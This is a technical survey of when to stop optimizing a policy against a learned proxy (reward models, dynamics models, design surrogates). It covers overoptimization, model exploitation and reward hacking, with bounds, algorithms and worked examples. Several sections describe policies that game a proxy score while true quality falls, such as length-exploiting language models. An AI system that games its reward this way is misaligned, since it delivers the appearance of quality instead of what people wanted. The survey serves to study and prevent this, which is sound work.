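# Early stopping of policy optimization against learned models and proxy objectives

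## Background: proxies, learned models and optimization past the useful point

Early stopping means ending an iterative training process before it converges, because further steps would make the result worse. It has long been routine in supervised learning, where a network learns to reproduce supplied labels. It is less settled in policy optimization, which improves a way of acting step by step, often guided by a score from another trained network. That score can rise throughout training while the quality people wanted improves for a while and then declines. Whoever runs the optimization usually has to choose when to stop without being able to observe that quality.

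### Policies, returns and proxies

A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. For a simulated robot the situation is a list of joint angles and velocities and the action is a set of forces at the joints; for a chatbot the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The rule is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A policy that acts for a while produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions with a reward r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at each step. The return of that trajectory is

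G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the usual convention and judge a policy π by its expected return J(π), the average of G over the trajectories that π produces. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to raise J(π). Work on chatbots usually shrinks the trajectory to a single step, so that the return is simply the score of one response.

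The true objective is what people actually care about, such as how far a real robot walks, whether a reader finds an answer useful, or how well a newly made protein works. Measuring it may take a laboratory, a panel of paid readers or hardware that can break. Developers therefore optimize a proxy, a stand-in that they can compute easily and that agrees reasonably well with the true objective on the cases they have checked. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with school exams. Marks normally track knowledge well enough, but a student with a strong enough incentive can raise them by cheating, without learning anything.

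### Learned stand-ins: dynamics models, reward models and surrogates

Some proxies are hand-written formulas, but many are neural networks fitted to a limited set of measurements. These networks differ in which part of the problem they replace.

A learned dynamics model, also called a world model, replaces the environment by predicting the next state, and in some versions the reward, from a state and an action. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) fit neural networks of this kind by minimizing the squared error of one-step predictions over recorded transitions. They then train the policy on trajectories simulated by these networks and return to the real environment only to collect more data. On simulated locomotion tasks, their full method matched the performance of algorithms that learn directly from the environment, with roughly a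 hundredth of the data.

A reward model is a network that replaces human judgement. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to predict which one they will prefer. It outputs a single number, which serves as the reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, in which both responses come from the starting policy, a language model already tuned on example answers. The reward model has therefore learned only from the kind of response that policy tends to write.

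A surrogate replaces a measurement of a design. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review this setting, whose applications include proteins, materials and neural network architectures. The starting point is a fixed set of designs with measured scores and no chance to measure more. The usual method fits a network f̂ to those pairs and then treats the design x itself as the thing to adjust:

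x(t+1) = x(t) + η ∇f̂(x(t)), for t = 0, …, T − 1

Here η is the step size, ∇f̂ is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and x(T) is the design sent to the workshop. This problem involves no policy, but it has the same form as the other two cases, and the number of steps T is a stopping point even if nobody chose it carefully.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the true score of a design is f(x) = x − x²/4, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 2 and falls back to 0 at x = 4. An engineer who does not know f has measured only evenly spaced designs between x = 0 and x = 0.5, and fits a straight line through the origin. With dense data from 0 to a, least squares gives a slope of 1 − 3a/16, or about 0.906 for a = 0.5.

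The line is a good model by ordinary standards. Its typical error over the measured range is 0.007, and its worst error is 0.016, at x = 0.5. Fresh measurements from the same range would confirm this.

The engineer then runs gradient ascent on the line, starting at x = 0 with step size 0.1. The slope is constant, so each step moves the design by 0.0906, and the sixth step takes it outside the measured range.

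| Steps | x | Score the line predicts | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 22 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 33 | 2.99 | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| 44 | 3.99 | 3.61 | 0.01 |

Stopping at step 22 is best. By step 44, the design has almost no real value, but its predicted score is about 3.6.

The prediction rises by the same 0.082 at every step, before and after the peak, so the engineer cannot find the peak from that column. If the true score instead followed the same curve only up to x = 0.5 and then continued in a straight line with slope 0.75, the engineer would have taken the same measurements, fitted the same line and recorded the same predictions at all 44 steps. But the true score after 44 steps would be about 3.05 and still rising, so stopping at step 22 would have been a mistake.

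The line is a deliberately poor choice of model. A quadratic fitted to the same points would recover f exactly, and the engineer could climb to the maximum and stay there. The line fails because it has the wrong form outside its data, as models of anything complicated usually do.

### Overoptimization

The stage after step 22, in which the proxy score still rises while the true objective falls, is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced it under controlled conditions with language models. Human labels are too expensive to collect at every point of a training run, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score first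 rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The experiment captures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. As Gao and colleagues point out, it leaves out any further gap between human labels and what people really want.

The same pattern occurs with learned dynamics models. When Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated swimming robot against a single learned model, the predicted return had risen by the end of each round of policy training, but the real return had dropped. But the pattern is not universal. Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in true return in 19.3% of experiments across a large sweep of small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards.

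Different research communities discovered this phenomenon independently and gave it different names. Researchers who work with dynamics models call it model exploitation and earlier called it model bias. In design optimization, Kim and colleagues call it objective hacking. Researchers who study reward functions use the term reward hacking, which is somewhat broader because it also covers policies that game a reward without ever having been useful.

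*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes the dynamics-model version of this problem. It calls two dynamics models T and T′ exploitable if some policy π has a higher return than another policy π′ under T but a lower return under T′. If T is the real environment and T′ the learned model, moving from π to π′ raises simulated return and lowers real return. The paper's central theorem applies to any set of policies that contains all small adjustments around some policy. Leaving aside models under which every policy scores the same, a learned model either ranks all the policies in the set exactly as the real environment does or reverses at least one pair. The same holds among nearly optimal policies. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It shows only that a reversed pair exists, not whether a given optimizer will encounter it or how much real return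 would be lost.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an optimized policy π and its starting policy π₀, it is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs x that π produces, measured in nats. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If optimization eliminates outputs that made up half of the starting policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A divergence budget is a cap on this quantity. An ensemble is a set of models for the same task that differ in their initial weights or their data. Their predictions tend to be similar near the data and to differ away from it, so some stopping rules use ensembles as monitors.

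A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from one moment in training. A stopping rule is a procedure that uses available signals to decide when to end the optimization or which checkpoint to keep. *EvalStop* (2026) gives a recent example for clusters where many training jobs share processors. Its rule ends a job after k consecutive declines in an evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint, which by then is k evaluations old. The oracle stopping point is the moment of best true performance on a run. Finding it requires measuring the true objective throughout the run, so researchers mostly use it to evaluate stopping rules that lack those measurements.

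### Why supervised early stopping does not carry over

Supervised learning has a standard solution to this problem. The developer sets aside part of the data, trains on the rest, and checks the error on the held-out part every few passes. This error falls while the network learns general patterns and rises once it starts to memorize accidents of the training set, at which point training stops. Because the held-out error fluctuates, practical versions wait for a set number of checks without improvement, called the patience, and then go back to the best checkpoint.

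Choosing a stopping criterion takes some care even in supervised learning. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, noted that most researchers chose the exact criterion ad hoc, and tested 14 criteria. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared criteria on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. They scored each criterion by the gap in test performance between the checkpoint it picked and the best one in the run, which is the supervised version of an oracle. No criterion was best in every case. If training ran to the end, picking a checkpoint by the metric of interest often worked at least as well as picking by a held-out loss, but the same metric could do worse when it was also used to decide when to stop training.

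Early stopping on held-out error depends on the held-out examples coming from the same source as the cases that matter. If they do, their error is a direct, though noisy, estimate of the error on those cases. Policy optimization against a learned model first fits the model and then optimizes the policy against it. The condition holds only in the first stage.

Supervised early stopping works as usual in the first stage, which fits the stand-in. Kurutach and colleagues train each dynamics model until its validation loss has failed to fall for 25 passes over the data, and Gao and colleagues reserve a tenth of their comparisons to compute a validation loss for the reward models. In the second stage, the policy changes while the stand-in stays frozen, so the stand-in's held-out loss cannot change. In the worked example, that loss is 0.007 at both step 0 and step 44, although by step 44 the line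 is wrong by 3.6 at the design the engineer has reached.

The held-out examples also don't test the proxy where the optimizer goes. They come from the same source as the original data, and the optimizer leaves that region because the proxy predicts higher scores elsewhere. Kurutach and colleagues make this point about cross validation, which can show that a model is accurate on states like those in the data, while policy training steers toward states where data is scarce and the model inaccurate. For language models, Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to prefer length itself, and the policy can then write answers longer than any the reward model has seen, where extra length may no longer help. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that in design problems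 the best designs may lie where measurements are scarce, so staying close to the data also has a drawback.

The supervised method of early stopping can be adapted by holding out some starting states, estimating the policy's return from them inside the learned model, and stopping when that estimate no longer improves. Kurutach and colleagues tried this and report that it helps only in part. The held-out states guard against a policy that has memorized particular starting positions. But the same learned model still scores the policy, so a policy that exploits the model's consistent errors also exploits them on held-out states.

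### Choosing where to stop

How, then, can someone choose a stopping point when the true objective is missing, or too expensive to measure at every step? The main answers in the literature are these:

- Compute a limit in advance, on the number of steps, the length of simulated trajectories or the distance from the starting policy.
- Watch other learned models during the run, and stop when they no longer agree that the policy is improving.
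- Pay for a few measurements of the true objective along the way.
- Save checkpoints and choose among them afterwards, using data that another policy has already collected.
- Change the objective so that running too long does little harm.

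## Limiting how far ahead a learned dynamics model is used

A learned dynamics model predicts one step at a time. To simulate a longer trajectory, a program feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input. Errors accumulate, and after enough steps the simulated robot is in states that the real one would never reach. A developer can limit these errors by setting a maximum number of steps for each simulation in advance. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument for doing so and introduces model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an algorithm that many later methods modify.

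### A guarantee on the real return

Janner and colleagues start from an inequality of the form

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − C

Here Ĵ(π) is the policy's expected return inside the learned model, J(π) is its real expected return, and C is an upper bound on the gap between them. If training raises the model return to more than C above the policy's real return before training, the real return must have risen.

C depends on two quantities that both use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

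- The model error ε_m is the average distance between the real and the predicted distribution of the next state and reward. The average runs over the states that π_D visits, where π_D is the policy that collected the data, and ε_m takes its value at the worst time step. A developer can estimate it from the model's validation loss.
- The policy shift ε_π is an upper limit on the distance between the action probabilities of π and π_D, in the state where they differ most. In practice developers measure the KL divergence between the policies and convert it.

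With r_max as the largest reward available in one step, Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives

C = 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1−γ)

The denominator is squared because differences accumulate with each step. If two processes drift apart by at most δ per step, their state distributions differ by at most tδ after t steps, and the sum of γ^t·tδ over all t is γδ/(1−γ)². The policy shift counts twice because the proof compares π with π_D in the real environment, then π_D in the real environment with π in the model, and the policies differ in both comparisons.

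With γ = 0.99, no policy shift and a model error of 0.01, this allowance C is 198·r_max. Every return lies between −100·r_max and 100·r_max, so two returns can differ by at most 200·r_max. The guarantee therefore rules out almost nothing, even for a model that most engineers would consider excellent.

### Branched rollouts and the best length

A branched rollout limits how far ahead the learned model is used by starting from a real recorded state and running for only k steps under the current policy. Simulations of one or fifteen steps can therefore be enough for a 1,000-step task. Kurutach and colleagues instead started their simulations from the task's own initial states, so a long task needed long simulations. Janner and colleagues point out that work of this kind was evaluated on shortened versions of the standard benchmarks.

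For the analysis, let J_branch(π) be the return of a trajectory that follows π_D in the real environment up to a random branching point and then follows π in the model for k steps. Theorem 4.2 states that

J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2r_max·[γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2)·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)]

The terms in γ^k shrink as k grows, because the old policy's data matters less. The term in k grows, because model errors accumulate. This looks like a trade-off with a best k somewhere in the middle, but a little algebra shows that the best k is always 0. Multiply the bracket by (1−γ) and use the identity γ^(k+1)/(1−γ) + γ^k = γ^k/(1−γ). The result is

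γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) + 2ε_π + k·(ε_m + 2ε_π)

Lengthening the rollout by one step lowers the first term by γ^k·ε_π and raises the last by ε_m + 2ε_π. The net change is ε_m + (2 − γ^k)·ε_π, which is positive for every k because γ^k never exceeds 1. The guarantee is therefore strongest with no model rollouts, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge.

The trouble comes from the expression ε_m + 2ε_π, which assumes the worst about how the model performs away from its data. They tested that assumption by training a model on data from one policy, continuing to optimize the policy without retraining the model, and measuring the model's loss on each intermediate policy. The error did rise with the KL divergence from the original policy, but it rose more slowly for models that had more data. So they replaced the worst case with ε_m′, the model's error on the states that the *current* policy visits, and approximated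 it as ε_m plus ε_π times the measured slope. Theorem 4.3 then reads

J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2r_max·[γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m′/(1−γ)]

(The main text of the paper averages this error over the old policy's states. The proof in its appendix averages over the new policy's states, and the argument needs that version.)

Multiplying by (1−γ) as before leaves

γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m′

One more step now changes the penalty by ε_m′ − γ^k·ε_π, so a longer rollout helps while γ^k is above ε_m′/ε_π. The best k is the smallest one for which γ^k ≤ ε_m′/ε_π. For γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.1, this works out as follows.

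| Model error on the current policy, ε_m′ | Best k | Penalty with no model (k = 0) | Penalty at the best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 2,000·r_max | 2,000·r_max |
| 0.09 | 11 | 2,000·r_max | 1,989·r_max |
| 0.05 | 69 | 2,000·r_max | 1,690·r_max |
| 0.01 | 230 | 2,000·r_max | 658·r_max |

The model is worth using only if its error on the current policy, ε_m′, is smaller than the policy shift. Near that threshold, the best rollout length is very sensitive to ε_m′. Halving the error from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the best length from 0 to 69, and ε_m′ is itself an extrapolation. Every penalty in the table also exceeds 200·r_max, the greatest possible gap between two returns, so the theorem guarantees nothing in any of these settings. It does support the qualitative conclusion that a moderately accurate model justifies short rollouts rather than none. Janner and colleagues use it in that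 way, and they chose the rollout lengths in their experiments by hand.

### MBPO in practice

The algorithm trains an ensemble of seven networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. It then repeats these steps:

1. Act once in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
2. Draw 400 recorded states at random and simulate k steps from each, with a randomly chosen ensemble member making each prediction.
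3. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated data.

The ensemble retrains on all the real data after each epoch of 1,000 real steps. The updates use soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains the policy alongside a critic, a second network that estimates the return from taking an action in a given state.

On three of the simulated control tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and an inverted pendulum), the rollout length k stayed at 1 throughout. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, it rose linearly from 1 to 15 between epochs 20 and 100. On the four-legged Ant it rose from 1 to 25 over the same epochs, and on Humanoid from 1 to 25 between epochs 20 and 300. The reason for increasing k is that the model improves with data, which makes longer rollouts acceptable.

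MBPO learned much faster than SAC alone, performing as well on Ant after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues then varied parts of the method on Hopper to find the source of the gain. When they gave SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO but no model, it learned only slightly faster than ordinary SAC, so the simulated data mattered. Fixing the rollout length k at 1 for the whole run kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough to simulate 200 steps, but policies trained on 200-step rollouts did worse than those trained on shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

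They also checked for the exploitation that the method was supposed to prevent. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns inside the model correlated closely with its returns in the real environment. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would lead it to overestimate.

These results are the strongest case for short rollouts, but they concern only how far each simulation runs. The rollout length k does not limit the number of policy updates, and with 20 to 40 updates per real step MBPO optimizes hard against its model. Fresh real data limits how far the policy can exploit the model's errors. The policy acts in the real environment throughout training, so if it drifts toward a state where the model overestimates the reward, it soon visits that state, and the next round of model training corrects the error. In the theorems' terms, each new batch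 of data brings the data-collecting policy closer to the current one and so lowers ε_π. Kurutach and colleagues also use a vote among the models in their ensemble to decide when to end each round of updates.

### Letting uncertainty set the length

A schedule like the one for Hopper gives every rollout the same length k at a given point in training. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) object that at every stage of training a model is accurate near its data and inaccurate elsewhere, so the useful length depends on where a rollout starts and where it goes. After each simulated step, their algorithm, MACURA, measures the ensemble's disagreement as the average pairwise divergence between its members' predicted distributions. If the disagreement reaches a threshold κ, MACURA discards that step and ends the rollout.

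MACURA sets the disagreement threshold κ from its own data. In each round of simulation, it takes the 95th percentile of disagreement after the first predicted step, when rollouts have only just left real states. It averages these values over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a user-tuned factor ξ. No rollout may exceed ten steps. MACURA also scales the number of policy updates to the amount of simulated data, so the policy trains less when rollouts end early. Few other methods tie the amount of optimization to rollout length.

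The accompanying theorem compares the returns of short rollouts in the model and in the real environment, and its allowance is

C = 2r_max·Δp·Σ (t+1)·γ^t, summed over the steps of the rollout

where Δp is the model's worst error inside the region where the ensemble agrees. For ten steps with γ = 0.99 the sum is about 52, so an error of 0.01 gives C ≈ 1.04·r_max, against a maximum ten-step return of about 9.6·r_max. This is a usable number, unlike the ones for MBPO, but it covers only the return within each rollout and leaves the return on the whole task aside. The theorem also requires stopping when either the simulated or the corresponding real trajectory leaves the trusted region. Nobody can observe the real one during simulation, so the algorithm watches the simulated one and assumes that the two stay close.

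MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most tasks, especially Ant and Humanoid, and often ended above SAC. Part of the margin came from how the methods explored. In the main comparison, MACURA explored the real environment with correlated random noise while MBPO acted deterministically, and MACURA did substantially worse on Humanoid when it also acted deterministically. The experiments with ξ are more informative about stopping. Large values destabilized training through model exploitation, as expected, but small values destabilized it too. The researchers suspect that very strict limits leave the critic with a narrow range of data, which it overfits.

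In a follow-up, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) argue that rollouts had to be short partly because the usual way of simulating adds unnecessary noise. An ensemble's predictions vary both because the environment is random and because the ensemble's members lack data. Standard simulation samples from both sources, so simulated trajectories spread more widely than real ones. Their method, Infoprop, estimates the environment's own randomness and treats the model's sample as a noisy signal about the real next state. It measures the information lost in each step as the remaining uncertainty, or entropy, about that state.

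Infoprop stops a rollout if, in any dimension of the state, the loss in a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of one-step losses on the real data or the accumulated loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. The second limit equals the total loss of a hundred very precise predictions. On Hopper this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, against 11 for MBPO and at most ten for MACURA, and the simulated data still followed the real distribution more closely. With these rollouts the policy matched or beat MACURA on several tasks. On Ant the average rollout length did not increase, and on Humanoid training became unstable, which the researchers attribute mostly to an overfitted critic. Cleaner simulated data also did not ensure stable learning in MACURA with small values of ξ.

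Both methods detect places where the ensemble members disagree, so they miss errors that all members make in the same way. Infoprop's derivation explicitly assumes that the average prediction has negligible bias inside the trusted region. Shared errors are also why held-out starting states fell short in Kurutach and colleagues' experiments.

### The edge-of-reach problem

All these methods treat a short rollout as the safe choice. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that cutting rollouts short can itself ruin training when the data is fixed. Offline reinforcement learning uses a recorded dataset with no further access to the environment, so it lacks the fresh data that protects MBPO.

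The argument turns on how the critic learns. Its estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s moves toward a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The target relies on the critic's own estimate at s′, a practice called bootstrapping. It works if s′ also appears somewhere in the data as a starting state s, because the estimate there then receives its own corrections. Suppose, though, that some policy can reach a state at step k of a rollout but no policy can reach it at an earlier step. Sims and colleagues call this an edge-of-reach state. It appears in the simulated data only as the last s′, so the critic uses its value in targets and never updates it. If that value happens to be too high, nothing lowers it, and the error spreads backward along the rollout, shrinking only by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.99 and five-step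 rollouts, 96% of it reaches step 1. Because policy training favors actions with high estimated values, it then steers the policy toward the states with the most inflated estimates.

To separate this effect from model error, they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. If model error were the only problem, performance should have improved. The table shows some results on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control data, where a score of about 100 means expert performance. MOBILE was the leading method that penalizes simulated steps where the ensemble is uncertain.

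| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

With the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalty in MOBILE and similar methods is zero. The researchers conclude that these penalties had accidentally been suppressing the edge-of-reach problem, since ensembles tend to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. On three datasets, the correlation between one such penalty and disagreement among critics at the same points ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. The problem barely affected HalfCheetah on two of its three datasets, so it also depends on the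 task.

In another check, which used the learned model with no penalty, the critic's values on Walker2d exceeded 10¹⁰. Values that high would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The average reward in the model was only 3.96 per step, the same as in the real environment, so model exploitation could not have caused the critic's values to explode.

The failure appears in a small artificial task where a point moves on a plane by adding its action to its position. The simulation uses the exact dynamics, and the only change from ordinary training is that rollouts last ten steps instead of the full 30. True return rose for the first 25 epochs, then fell as the policy began to aim for positions with overestimated values. After about 160 epochs, the policy ignored the reward altogether and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which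 made up 0.4% of the states seen in training, solved the problem completely. Because the dynamics were exact, model error cannot explain the fall in return.

### Replies: fix the values or lengthen the rollouts

Sims and colleagues keep the short rollouts and correct the critic. Their method, RAVL, trains an ensemble of critics, ten on most datasets, and uses their lowest estimate in every target. The critics disagree most at states they have never updated, so taking the minimum lowers those values most. RAVL kept its performance with the true dynamics, as the table shows, and roughly matched the best earlier methods with a learned model. Sims and colleagues caution that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so edge-of-reach effects dominate, and that on harder problems edge-of-reach and model errors may occur together. Consistent with this, RAVL did better on tasks with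 camera images when they also kept the usual penalty on model uncertainty.

The other reply lengthens the rollouts, and it comes from Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. If the critic's target covers H simulated steps, it becomes

r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·Q(final state and action)

and the untrustworthy estimate at the end carries a weight of γ^H. With γ = 0.99 that weight is 0.95 for five steps, 0.53 for 64 steps and 0.006 for 512. A longer rollout therefore exchanges errors in the critic for errors in the model's predicted rewards, which is a good exchange if the model generalizes well. The theorems behind MBPO could not reveal this exchange, because they contain terms for model error and policy shift but none for errors in the critic.

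Their algorithm, NEUBAY, starts from any recorded state and ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold, without the short maximum length that MACURA imposes. Its rollouts routinely run for 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was competitive with the leading cautious methods and set new best results on seven.

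NEUBAY also drops the penalties on uncertain actions. It treats the ensemble as a set of plausible worlds and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them, so that the policy can learn which world it is in as it acts. Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two slot machines, only one of which appears in the data. A sufficiently cautious agent never tries the other machine, even if it pays better. Their agent tries it briefly and switches if it pays better, but loses a little if the familiar machine is the better one. Accordingly, NEUBAY's advantage was clearest on low-quality datasets, where staying close to the recorded behavior brings little benefit.

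This result is consistent with the finding that 200-step rollouts hurt MBPO on Hopper. MBPO used one fixed length for all rollouts, while NEUBAY stops each one according to its own uncertainty and uses layer normalization in its dynamics model to control accumulating errors. MBPO also collects real data, which probably gives it some protection from edge-of-reach states, since a policy that heads for one soon reaches it in the real environment, and later rollouts can then start there. Sims and colleagues leave open how these states affect learning with fresh data.

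### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Short rollouts remain the default for policies that learn inside a dynamics model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls short rollouts and ensembles "The Modern Dyna", after the 1990 algorithm that first mixed real and simulated experience. Ni and colleagues also describe short horizons as the dominant practice and contrast their own results with it. Newer methods mostly end rollouts when uncertainty reaches a limit instead of after a fixed number of steps, which allows rollouts of 100 steps in Infoprop and several hundred in NEUBAY.

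*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also uses truncation when training the dynamics model itself. It trains the model on its own multi-step forecasts and cuts each forecast off when average uncertainty reaches a threshold. It sets the threshold from the model's uncertainty at a chosen forecast step during the last ten iterations of a warm-up phase. Every forecast runs for at least four steps, so the model always learns from some multi-step errors.

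Even the offline methods need a separate decision about when to stop training the policy. Sims and colleagues trained RAVL for 3,000 epochs on the medium-expert datasets and 1,000 on the others, and reported the final performance.

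## Computing a stopping point from a bound on reward error

Ending rollouts early does not determine how long to keep improving the policy. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for the case where the dynamics are exact and only the reward is wrong. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true one, which must come from outside the training run, a developer can compute a stopping point from the proxy alone. The same geometry explains why the true return can rise at first and fall later.

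### Policies as points in a polytope

The analysis covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This gives one number per state-action pair, so a policy becomes a point in a space with one axis for each pair. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that pair and adding up the results gives the expected return:

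J(π) = Σ η(s, a)·R(s, a)

The return is therefore a linear function of η, although it can be a very complicated function of the policy's action probabilities.

The points that correspond to policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, like a cube. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Any local maximum of a linear function on a polytope is also a global maximum, and the function always reaches its maximum at a corner.

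The polytope has fewer dimensions than the space around it. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 state-action frequencies, but they must be consistent with the environment's transitions, so policies can differ in only 20 dimensions. Any part of a reward orthogonal to those dimensions adds the same amount to every policy's return, such as a bonus that the policy gains on entering a state and loses again on leaving it. Karwowski and colleagues remove such parts by projecting the reward onto the polytope's dimensions, an operation they write as M. They then measure the distance between two rewards by the angle between their projections. The angle is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

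This angle is closely related to a family of reward distances defined in *STARC* (2023). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for every distance in the family, a small value is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, the true return lost by optimizing the wrong reward. The angle is therefore a sensible quantity to bound, if a bound can be found.

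### Why the true return can turn down

Suppose training follows the path of steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance in the polytope. In the interior, that direction is the projected proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true return rises too.

Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope, for example when the probability of some action falls to zero. The path then slides along the face, in the direction closest to the proxy that the face allows. If this new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true return starts to fall while the proxy return keeps rising. This can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face.

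The true return may keep rising along the new face, but the path usually meets many faces and changes direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path (their Proposition 3). As optimization continues, the path therefore points further away from the proxy, and the true return is more likely to fall. They expect most policy optimization methods to follow roughly this path, because gradient methods resemble it, but they do not prove this.

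### The stopping rule

Let R₁ be the proxy, and let θ be the largest angle that the true reward could make with it. A training step at an angle φ to the projected proxy could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward. If φ + θ > 90°, at least one possible true reward declines during the step. This condition is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ, and cos φ is easy to compute from the proxy gain.

Theorem 1 states this for any two policies A and B. For θ up to 90°, some true reward within θ of the proxy gives A a higher return than B if and only if

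(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖M R₁‖

Here J₁ is the proxy return and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of occupancy distance. Corollary 1 turns the theorem into a rule for stopping the run just before the first step that satisfies the inequality. Every step up to that point has raised the return under every candidate true reward.

The published pseudocode appears to have this inequality backwards. Its loop continues while the gain is at or below the threshold, so from an interior starting point, where the gain is largest, it would usually exit immediately and return the untrained policy. Karwowski and colleagues kept the same line in the ICLR 2024 conference version. But their summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and their description of the experiments both match the corollary.

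### A worked example

Suppose an assistant receives one of two questions equally often and can give a long or a short answer to each. Let x be the probability of a long answer to the first question and y the probability of a long answer to the second. The possible policies form a unit square that differs from the occupancy polytope only in scale, so angles are the same in both.

The proxy adds 1 for a long answer to the first question and 0.2 for a long answer to the second, so its reward vector is (1, 0.2), which has length 1.02 and lies 11.3° above the x-axis. Training starts at (0.5, 0.5) and moves along this vector until it reaches the wall x = 1 at (1, 0.6). From there it can only move up the wall toward (1, 1), and each unit of distance adds 0.2 of proxy return instead of 1.02.

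The rule stops at the wall if 0.2 < 1.02 · sin θ, which holds when θ exceeds about 11.3°. With θ = 20°, the true reward can point anywhere from 8.7° below the x-axis to 31.3° above it. The table shows the true gain over the starting policy for three true rewards of length 1.

| True reward for long answers | Gain at the wall (1, 0.6) | Gain at the corner (1, 1) | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
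| (0.989, −0.151), 20° below the proxy | 0.479 | 0.419 | saves 0.060 |
| (0.981, 0.196), same direction as the proxy | 0.510 | 0.588 | forgoes 0.078 |
| (0.854, 0.520), 20° above the proxy | 0.479 | 0.687 | forgoes 0.208 |

Stopping is better than continuing only if long answers to the second question are actually bad, which is true for about 22% of the angles in the range. If every angle were equally likely, continuing to the corner would add 0.077 on average. Following the rule means giving up that average gain to avoid a possible loss of 0.06.

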